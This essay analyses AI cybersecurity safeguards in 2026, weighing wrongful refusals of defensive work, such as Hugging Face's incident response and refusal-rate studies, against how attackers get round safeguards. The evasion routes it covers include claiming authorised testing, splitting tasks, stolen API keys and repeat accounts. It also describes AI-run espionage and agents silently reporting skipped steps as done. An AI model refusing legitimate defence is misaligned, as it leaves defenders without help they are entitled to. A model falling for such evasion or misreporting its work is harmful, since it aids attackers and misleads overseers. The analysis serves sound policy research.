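The attack ran from 9 to 13 July. The models took about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on Saturday 11 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the official report by the IT company noze. Hugging Face's team couldn't realistically review them all by hand. It wanted AI agents to work out the order of events, find which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

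For this, the team had to send the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

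These refusals look like mistakes even by Anthropic's own rules, which classed this kind of work as benign. The safety margin may explain them, since a log full of working exploits looks alarming even when the work is benign. Falling back from Fable to Opus 4.8 probably wouldn't have solved the problem, since Hugging Face had also tried an Opus model, and Opus 5 wasn't out yet.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside company. GLM-5.2 helped the team decode the attacker's disguised traffic. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered once it could read that traffic. A company that stopped there might have left the rest in use, unless it replaced all its credentials as a precaution.

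Hugging Face did not say how long the delay lasted. It wrote that AI had let it do in hours what would usually take days, so switching models probably delayed it by hours at most. A company with no other model to switch to could have been delayed much longer. After hosting a briefing by the team, Evron wrote in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents.

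The refusals slowed Hugging Face's investigation, which is a smaller harm than delaying the discovery of the attack, and there is no sign that they let the attacker stay longer. The company's security tools had produced alerts during the attack but hadn't given them a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its systems to page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the story, because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. The company was more moderate in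 its written disclosure, saying that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a model of their own ready as well.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) fairly notes that this one disclosure doesn't establish that commercial models generally fail people responding to attacks. The disclosure does show that they can fail a well-known company during a real emergency.

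Cisco's threat research group, Talos, discussed the case in *The Safety Penalty*. Talos said the switch to GLM-5.2 had delayed Hugging Face's response, but not by how long. More usefully, it pointed out that Hugging Face could change models quickly because its business is hosting open-weight models, and most organisations don't have that expertise. Talos didn't report a second incident, so the article shouldn't count as separate evidence that refusals are common.

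*Sorry, I can't help with that*, a later Talos newsletter, says that when a company has automated its investigations, a refusal can halt the process until a person steps in, which gives the attacker more time. Talos also worried that attackers might trigger refusals on purpose. That seems possible, because Anthropic's classifiers check the files a model reads as well as the user's words, and an intruder has some control over what those files contain.

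### Complaints about routine work

Most wrongful blocks happen on ordinary days and do much less harm. In April 2026, the technology site PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun refusing security work it had done a few days earlier. Tim Becker, a researcher, tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. If a conversation already contained something Claude had flagged as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and the researcher had to start over.

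Some of those blocks were probably intentional. Anthropic later put exploit development in its high-risk category, so blocking it was a mistake only if the researcher had permission, which Claude couldn't check. Other April complaints are harder to explain as intentional blocks. One developer reported that Claude Code gave an error when asked to analyse its own source code, and a GitHub issue described agents failing when they came across security-related content in a project.

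Anthropic had acknowledged on its help page that the new safeguards might flag legitimate work, and offered a form to request an exemption. The form worked for some people. The security tester who wrote *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* got approval a few days after applying. In the meantime, the error message suggested switching to the much older Claude Sonnet 4.

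The complaints grew when Fable 5 came out in June. In *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026), Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai said that terms central to routine defence, such as "CVEs" and "impact analysis", frequently sent the company's requests to Opus 4.8. Khera believed Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of about 5%, but had seen "significantly more". Khera and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic's figure was an average trigger rate over all sessions, and a security company should expect a higher one.

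After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, the security researcher Katie Moussouris warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's next classifier did flag more harmless coding requests. The company then loosened its rules for Opus 5 later in July, so the damage to defenders was at least partly temporary.

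Some professionals avoid wrongful blocks by not upgrading. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that they still used Opus 4.6 for security work because "newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis". Users like this may rarely have a request blocked, but they do all their work with a weaker model, and a count of refusals won't include that loss.

In November, an Estonian developer who wasn't a security specialist described asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on (./techtipsy, *Fuck your AI safeguards*, 2026). Claude found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but after the developer told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it.

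By then, Anthropic's published rules allowed everyone to patch known flaws and allowed users of its newer models to search source code for flaws as well. If the account is complete, the block was a false positive. It may have happened because the conversation now described a real weakness, which could have made the next step look more dangerous than the first. Or Claude may have tried to demonstrate the flaw before repairing it, which can look like writing an exploit.

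A developer can usually write a one-line fix by hand, so the block did little direct harm. It would do more harm to someone who had asked Claude because they didn't know how to fix the flaw, since they would be left with a product they know to be vulnerable. This developer turned to open-weight models hosted in the EU, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

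The developer knew about Anthropic's verification programme and objected to nearly every part of it: waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data storage, handing over a passport or identity card, and possibly being rejected anyway. Those conditions are a lot to ask of someone who wants to change one line of their own code, though they may be reasonable for someone who wants to build attack tools all year.

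### How far the complaints can show frequency

Like the complaints about Codex on GitHub, these reports show that wrongful blocks happen and how they affect defenders, but not how often they happen. Several critics also have a commercial interest in the complaint because they sell products such as security services or access to open models.

Press coverage makes the known cases of wrongful blocks look more numerous than they are, because Talos, Evron, trainers at the SANS Institute and many journalists all discussed the same refusals at Hugging Face. But some cases go unreported because users switch models without complaining. To estimate a rate, researchers need to send a known set of requests and count the refusals.

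### Studies of refusals on defensive requests

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI tested three models on 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 times, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

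Refusal rates varied much more by task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused more often when students mentioned their authorisation. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "blue team" or "authorized", and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these phrases and sent the requests again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models refused 50% of requests that had both a claim of authorisation and an attack-related word, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

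Such claims are unreliable because attackers can make them too. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes another study in which agents accepted harmful requests presented as legitimate security testing. But if a model treats a claim as suspicious instead of just ignoring it, honest defenders who explain themselves are worse off than those who say nothing.

The study probably overstates some of its refusal rates. Campbell and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain both, and a helpful answer about hardening might mention a "potentially dangerous" setting. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the automated method counted 50%. The overall rate was 12.2%, so that sample can't have been typical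 and doesn't give a simple correction for the headline figure.

A few of the requests were also less clearly defensive than the study suggests. For example, one student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team, and refusing that request isn't obviously wrong. All three models also date from 2024, before AI companies put today's cybersecurity classifiers in front of their models, so the results are weak evidence of how often a defender would be blocked now.

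A July 2026 test of newer models got a much more favourable result for defensive work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 31 questions about two simulated attacks (a defaced website and a ransomware infection), which the models had to answer by searching the company's logs. The researchers also set 39 hacking puzzles, and ran every question and puzzle three times.

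| Model | Refusals in 93 defensive runs | Refusals in 117 hacking runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |

Fable 5 and Sol could evidently distinguish these two kinds of work. Fable refused every hacking puzzle before taking any action, but it refused only about 5% of the defensive runs and answered 95.7% of the defensive questions correctly. However, it refused five times over three runs through the investigation, so someone completing the whole investigation once would encounter one or two refusals. The account had also passed the lower level of OpenAI's verification before some of the GPT-5.6 runs, so an unverified user might see more refusals than GPT-5.6's zero counts suggest.

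Hugging Face fared differently that same month, but it was also doing different work. The test used narrow questions about old, public data, and the models mostly wrote searches. Hugging Face sent commands and code from a new attack in bulk and needed help decoding them. Campbell and colleagues found a similar difference, with no refusals on log analysis and many on malware. Defenders seem much more likely to be refused when the model has to read the attacker's tools than when it only has to read the traces those tools left.

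Two other tests recorded refusals while measuring something else. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate text-based environments. Four Claude models refused a total of 3,696 items, nearly always with the message about "violative cyber content", and no other company's models refused any. Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Opus 5 refused 64%, while the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%.

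The fall from 80% to 41% between the two versions of Fable supports Anthropic's claim that it has been tuning its classifiers. But Opus 5 refused only a fifth less often than Fable 5, though Anthropic had expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less. Anthropic's estimate and the test cover very different requests, so both figures could be accurate. The gap between them suggests that people with unusual work may see much less improvement than the average user.

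*GlobeBench* also gives some support to the complaint that earlier messages cause later blocks. Opus 5 refused 73% of items that depended on something more than 40 turns back, compared with 41% of the others. Fable 5.1 showed no such difference, so Anthropic may have fixed the problem in that model.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on 89 tasks, under normal conditions and with restricted permissions. Safeguards flagged 98 attempts, all on 16 of the tasks, and four tasks accounted for almost half of the flags. One of the four was about assembling proteins, so not every flag concerned cybersecurity. This clustering suggests that the risk of a flag depends heavily on the type of work.

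Opus 5 was flagged 8 times under normal conditions and 20 times when it had no administrator rights. An agent without those rights may try to find a way around the restriction, which can look like an intruder trying to gain extra privileges. If so, a company that sensibly limits what its agents can do may get more flags.

Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning levels on security work and reported that higher reasoning levels sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. A security team could therefore pay more for extra reasoning and get a less useful result.

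Refusals also do more harm when no person is watching. Campbell and colleagues pointed out that a person who is refused can reword the request or do the work by hand, but an automated agent may fail silently and report the job as complete. A company might then believe it had secured a machine when the agent had skipped the step.

### A block as a sign of a vulnerability

Defenders can occasionally learn something useful from a block. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026) describes what the security company calls Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. The idea is that when safeguards stop a model from helping an attacker, the block itself can indicate a security problem that defenders can act on.

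A block is stronger evidence of a serious flaw in the code when the safeguards make fewer mistakes. Suppose they block 60% of reviews of code with a serious flaw and 6% of reviews of code without one. A block then multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by ten, and the code deserves a closer look. If they instead block 30% of reviews of code without one, a block only doubles the odds. Fewer false positives would interrupt less of defenders' work and make the remaining blocks more informative.

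Attackers can presumably notice the same signal, which is a minor reason not to announce every block. The signal helps defenders much less than an answer would, because they still have to find and fix the flaw without the model's help.

### When the victim has not applied in advance

The companies' main remedy for blocked defenders is verified access. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. The access could help Hugging Face improve its security, but it came too late for the first analysis. It also covered OpenAI's models, but the models that had refused were Anthropic's.

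A company that applies during an attack may not hear back in time. Suppose Hugging Face had noticed the intruder on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day, and applied at once. Even under the two-day target Anthropic now has for its lowest tier, the answer would have come on Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended. Approval could still have helped with the investigation, but it would have come too late to help stop the attack.

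A company under attack is also hard to vet for wider access. It has to prove its identity and secure its accounts while an intruder may be using its credentials, and an AI company has reason to be careful about giving more access to an account the intruder might control. At OpenAI, at least, retrying blocked requests in the meantime could make things worse, because a high volume of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on the whole account.

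Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the attack, objected in an article for the training organisation SANS: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee advised security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one. DeGrazia, who teaches a course on using local models in investigations, agreed in *When Frontier Models Say No* but didn't think defenders should use only local models, since the leading commercial ones are usually better.

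Running a capable model takes expensive hardware and people who know how to use it. Talos suggested cheaper arrangements, such as renting computing power to run a model of one's choice, sending only refused requests to a smaller model, or sharing a model with other companies in the same industry. Like verified access, all of these must be set up in advance.

For a small organisation that has made no preparations, the most realistic option is probably to hire an incident response firm that already has verified access. To use Claude for client work, the firm would also need separate approval from Anthropic. The organisation could then get help within hours without applying for anything itself, if enough firms have been approved and one is available.

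## Whether the restrictions stop attackers

The restrictions hinder defenders, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent attacks. Most of the public evidence on whether they do comes from AI companies' own reports about attackers they caught. The companies clearly catch serious attackers, but often only after the attackers have broken into several organisations.

### Two campaigns that Anthropic found in 2025

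In mid-2025, a criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000, and Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to ask for. The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing.

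Anthropic found the campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", which suggests that investigators were looking for misuse rather than responding to a routine alert. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. It did not say whether the extortion stopped. The criminal still had the stolen data and could keep demanding money without Claude.

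The campaign hit seventeen organisations in a month, or about four a week. Anthropic might have spared about four of them by finding the campaign a week earlier, provided the criminal couldn't have kept up the same pace without Claude.

The same kind of search uncovered a Chinese group that had used Claude over a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The group appears to have compromised major telecoms providers and government databases.

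Anthropic's monitoring worked better against a second Chinese group, which the company believes is state-sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators claimed to work for security firms and split each attack into tasks that individually looked legitimate.

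This time, the group's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took, but the group had time for a handful of break-ins. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. During that time, the group may have kept using accounts that Anthropic hadn't found yet.

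The safeguards weren't the only reason there were few break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Attackers who use better models will probably lose less time to such mistakes.

The bans also couldn't remove the spies from networks they had already entered, and the group had apparently handed some of that access to other teams. Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations may have done more good, because a victim who knows about an intruder can look for them and shut them out. An AI company can sometimes see an attack in its customers' conversations before the victim notices it, and a count of bans leaves out this benefit of monitoring.

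### Stopping an attacker before the first prompt

Anthropic's clearest success was against a North Korean group that tricks software developers with fake job interviews. The group created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. It had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to it.

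The group carried on without Claude. Anthropic cites outside research that counted more than 140 victims of the campaign worldwide. The ban may have reduced that number, but nobody knows how many victims there would have been if the group had kept using Claude.

OpenAI has also relied on information from outside its own products. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links one set of ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who were posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In another case, OpenAI (2025) connected accounts to publicly reported hacking groups with apparent links to Chinese intelligence. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

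These clues work best against attackers who are careless or have already been caught elsewhere. A new group with a clean email address may be detectable only from its conversations, and a review can come too late. When a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware, samples appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. People had uploaded them from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, so the malware may already have been in use. Blocking the request would have prevented more harm than banning the account the next day.

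### Attacks reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical of misuse.

| Attacker | Reported damage | What Anthropic reported about stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, email taken from at least 8, over 300,000 identity records stolen from one government authority | Activity disrupted |
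| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another | Accounts banned, victims and authorities contacted |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations targeted, data or access gained at 3 or more | Accounts banned, extra monitoring added |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim, then attacks on roughly 30 AI companies in four days | Activity disrupted, attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |
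| French-speaking political hacker | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Activity disrupted |

Anthropic did not publish how it detected these attackers or how long each had used Claude before it noticed them, so outsiders can't tell whether its detection has become faster since 2025. It did disclose that the political hacker's campaign ran for a month and that a ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen API key for about three weeks.

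Three weeks is a long time compared with how quickly these attackers worked. One ShinyHunters affiliate took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A check that takes a day would be too late for that victim, but it could still protect the next victim.

Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos models. All the attackers it found used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are mostly weaker. This is what should happen if the restrictions on the strongest models work. But the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months, and few organisations had Mythos at all. Attackers may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

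The Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is better evidence that restricting access can work. The attempts also suggest that criminals think the restricted models are worth having.

OpenAI's 2026 threat reports provide less evidence about hacking. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, cover scams, covert influence and what OpenAI calls "virtual targeting". The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT for code to automate social media logins.

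### How attackers get around a ban

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking hackers who used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions, making a small improvement to their malware each time. Banning one of their ChatGPT accounts would barely have hindered them, and each had little history for OpenAI to examine.

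Some banned groups come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a covert influence operation, probably from Russia. OpenAI can make this harder by blocking new registrations as well as banning accounts. It did both against scammers in Cambodia in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Attackers can also use other people's accounts. The French-speaking hacker ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, spreading the work across them so it blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from companies they had broken into and used those keys to attack other companies. Anthropic says all the keys came from customers' systems and its own systems were not compromised.

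An attacker with a stolen API key can get around much of the account-level system. The owner's good record makes the attacker look trustworthy, and the owner pays the bill. If the AI company bans the account, it cuts off an innocent customer while the attacker switches to another key. Cancelling the key and warning its owner is a better response, but the company first has to realise that the key was stolen.

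Attackers may be able to pass identity checks. The extortionist who wanted the unreleased model also used bots to get through automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and saved the verified accounts for later. Anthropic didn't report that the bots got through its own verification programme, but a check that relies on similar automation could have the same weakness.

Splitting up the work has also helped attackers who use OpenAI's models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that after OpenAI's systems blocked direct requests for malware, Russian-language operators asked for help with the code one step at a time. They had to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, so the block probably still slowed them down and might have made a beginner give up.

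Attackers who lose access to an AI model can often manage without it. OpenAI found in October 2025 that the groups it banned were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. If such a group loses ChatGPT, it can go back to working more slowly or try another model.

### Which models attackers use

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many attackers still prefer commercial models to open-weight ones. This matters because restricting commercial models would achieve little if attackers could do everything they wanted with open-weight models.

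CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that were active between May and August, and all four got around the safeguards of the AI models they used, often by claiming that the work was authorised testing (Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models*, 2026, summarising an article in WIRED). The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare.

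This reflects badly on the safeguards, but it also suggests that better ones could help. The groups had DeepSeek models that nobody could take away from them, but they risked losing their accounts to use Claude. Claude must have been more capable or more convenient, so losing it would have hindered them. It is certainly useful to skilled people. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reported that researchers broke into OpenAI in under 72 hours with Claude's help.

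CrowdStrike could study these groups only because all four had left their servers open to anyone on the internet. More careful attackers may prefer to run an open-weight model on their own machines, and researchers would be less likely to find them. Attackers in general may therefore depend on Claude less than these four groups do.

Some state-linked groups appear to rely on open-weight models. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often, so the increase doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

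Other attackers combine models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the groups OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their plans. One set of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had recently flagged an attacker whom OpenAI had already disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again warns that attackers may use different models at different stages.

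How easily an attacker can switch probably depends on the task. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

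An open-weight model can probably replace Claude for much of the malware writing, because the attacker can test each piece and try again. Working inside a live network is harder, since a mistake can alert the victim. The 54 accounts also had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Restricting the best models may therefore do little about common misuse but hold back some of the most dangerous attackers.

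### How much delay a restriction can buy

If attackers are willing to switch models, restricting the best ones protects against them only until open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in cyber capability, and it found a smaller gap in later tests.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High-level safeguards, on 5 February 2026. If the gap were still six to ten months, open-weight models would have matched it between August and early December, and its safeguards would by now no longer be keeping that level of skill from anyone who can run those models. Open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, between March and July 2027. A narrower gap would make both dates earlier.

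AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve six months behind the best models, they can complete tasks about 41% as long (2^(−6/4.7)). If they are ten months behind, the figure is about 23%. An attacker who has to switch to an open-weight model can still get help, but has to do more of the work of planning and connecting the steps.

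These estimates assume that the restriction keeps attackers out in the meantime. An attacker who gets into Astra with a stolen key faces no delay. Other attackers may face a delay longer than the gap, because they also need suitable hardware and the skill to set up the model.

A six-month head start is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can find them. Six months is plenty of time to install a software update but may not be enough to replace old equipment in a hospital or a power station. If wrongful blocks and slow verification keep defenders from using a new model for two of those months, their head start shrinks to four.

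### The limits that OpenAI lists

OpenAI doesn't expect its safeguards to stop everyone. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it published a list of remaining risks, several of which match what attackers have since done.

The first is that imprecise monitoring delays the review of real attackers by mixing them with false alarms. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a system raised about 1,090 flags to catch 90 attackers. If reviewers checked 100 flags a day in random order, they would need 11 days, and the average attacker would wait more than five days for a review. An attacker working at the pace of the 2025 extortion campaign could hit about three more victims in that time. Reviewers can shorten the wait by starting with the most alarming cases, but this doesn't help with an attacker whose activity looks ordinary.

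Many dangerous attackers look fairly ordinary. Guru and colleagues gave the Chinese espionage group from 2025 the maximum risk score of 100, yet it had used 30 attack techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude to other tools so that the attack could run largely by itself. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques could easily rank this group below an amateur who used more of them.

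OpenAI also expects that some malicious people could pass its vetting, that its identity verification supplier could make mistakes, and that banned users could return under new names. These failures make each other worse because OpenAI's later safeguards, such as Astra's stricter refusals for flagged users, rely heavily on an account's history. A banned attacker who gets through a faulty identity check starts again with a clean record and avoids the stricter refusals.

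Testers have also found ways past the safeguards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI argued that the remaining risk was acceptable because universal jailbreaks are hard to find, it can fix the ones that become public, and anyone who uses one still faces monitoring and enforcement. That is a reasonable argument for several layers of protection, but the monitoring is imprecise and attackers can evade bans.

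### What researchers would need to measure prevention

The study by Guru and colleagues is probably the closest thing to public statistics on cyber bans, but it can't show how many attacks the bans prevented. The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned, chosen because the company had enough detail about what they did. The risk score measures how concerning the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded.

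The study's main trend is also hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. This could be because attackers became more dangerous or because Anthropic got better at finding the dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Companies could publish several figures without naming any attacker or revealing how they detect misuse.

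| Figure | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Number of cybersecurity bans, separate from other bans | How much enforcement concerns hacking, which Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans in early 2026 can't show |
| Time from the first harmful request to the ban | Whether detection comes before or after the break-ins |
| Known victims before and after each ban | Whether the attack stopped, slowed down or continued |
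| Share of banned attackers who return, and how soon | How long a ban lasts in practice |
| Share of cybersecurity bans later reversed | A minimum estimate of how often the company bans the wrong person |

AI companies don't always know what an attacker does after a ban, because they can't see the attacker's activity elsewhere. They could learn some of this by working with victims, police and security firms, as they already do in individual cases.

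Even complete figures on bans would leave out the attackers that companies missed. Researchers could estimate how many there are by comparing two independent lists of attackers. Suppose an AI company has banned 60 hacking groups, and a security firm separately identifies 20 groups that used the same company's models. If the company had already banned 12 of those 20, it caught 60% of the firm's sample. If it caught the same share of all groups, there would be about 100 in total (60 divided by 0.6), and the company would have missed about 40.

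CrowdStrike's four groups could start such a comparison if Anthropic disclosed which of them it had already banned. Four is far too few for a precise estimate, and the two lists may not be independent. Groups that leave their servers open are probably careless in other ways that make them easier for Anthropic to catch. If so, the comparison would overstate how many attackers Anthropic finds.

Researchers could also compare attacks before and after a company changes its rules. In July 2026, Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws. Researchers could compare weekly counts of attempted attacks before and after that change with counts for a model whose rules stayed the same. This would give some indication of whether the looser rule helped attackers. A rule change on an existing model would be a better test, because the release of a more capable model would complicate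 the comparison.

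## Who should decide who gets access

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the entry conditions for their defender programmes, and until the summer of 2026 they also chose the members. Since then the US government has become increasingly involved in choosing them. The companies and their critics disagree about how many defenders should get the strongest models and who should be able to refuse them access.

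### A small group first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic had already found thousands of zero-days with the model. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the makers of the most important software to fix it first.

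This is an efficient way to use limited access, because one repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, as Anthropic reported when it added about 150 organisations. The slow part of the work was now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting repairs installed, rather than finding them.

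In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which provides time but doesn't ensure that people use it well. They think restricting access is worthwhile but has drawbacks, because the public waits longer for useful models and outsiders can't easily check a developer's claims about a model that few people can use.

Restricting access may also give only a short head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks of the April announcement. On 24 July, Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for bugs, a task at which it nearly matched Mythos 5. Glasswing's members therefore had a lead of about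 three and a half months in that kind of work.

### Broad access for anyone verified

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan released the month Glasswing launched, argued against confining these models to "a very small number of approved partners". Criminals can already do real harm with mid-range models, so most defenders face AI-assisted attacks whether or not they have good AI themselves. OpenAI would give access to trusted defenders at every level, with stricter vetting and monitoring for models that are more powerful or refuse fewer requests.

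Admitting more people this way also gives attackers more accounts to steal. At the invented rate used earlier, where 0.1% of users have their account stolen or accept a bribe each year, a programme with 20,000 users would have about 20 such cases annually, while one with 50 organisations of 25 users each would have about one. OpenAI reduces the danger by limiting what its larger group can use, so "broad access" doesn't include its most capable cybersecurity models.

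The companies' tiers are now more alike than their arguments in April suggested. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of those.

### Whether small organisations are left exposed

A small hospital can benefit from Glasswing without belonging to it. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the hospital installs the update. But the update may also help attackers identify the flaw, so the hospital has to install it before someone builds an exploit.

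Updating a hospital's software is difficult. Staff have to test each update because a faulty one can stop equipment from working, and they can't easily shut down systems that run all day. If even one in 100 of the flaws that Glasswing's partners found affected the hospital's software, its staff would have 100 more flaws to fix.

The shortage of skilled attackers has also given small organisations some protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research from 2017 that found turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If AI does that work, attackers can pursue targets that weren't previously worth the effort.

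Releasing Mythos Preview to large firms first probably made small organisations safer than releasing it to everyone at once, which would have given attackers the model on the same day. Small organisations will be in danger if the head start ends before the repairs reach them. Giving a small hospital its own login wouldn't necessarily help, because it may have nobody to supervise the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

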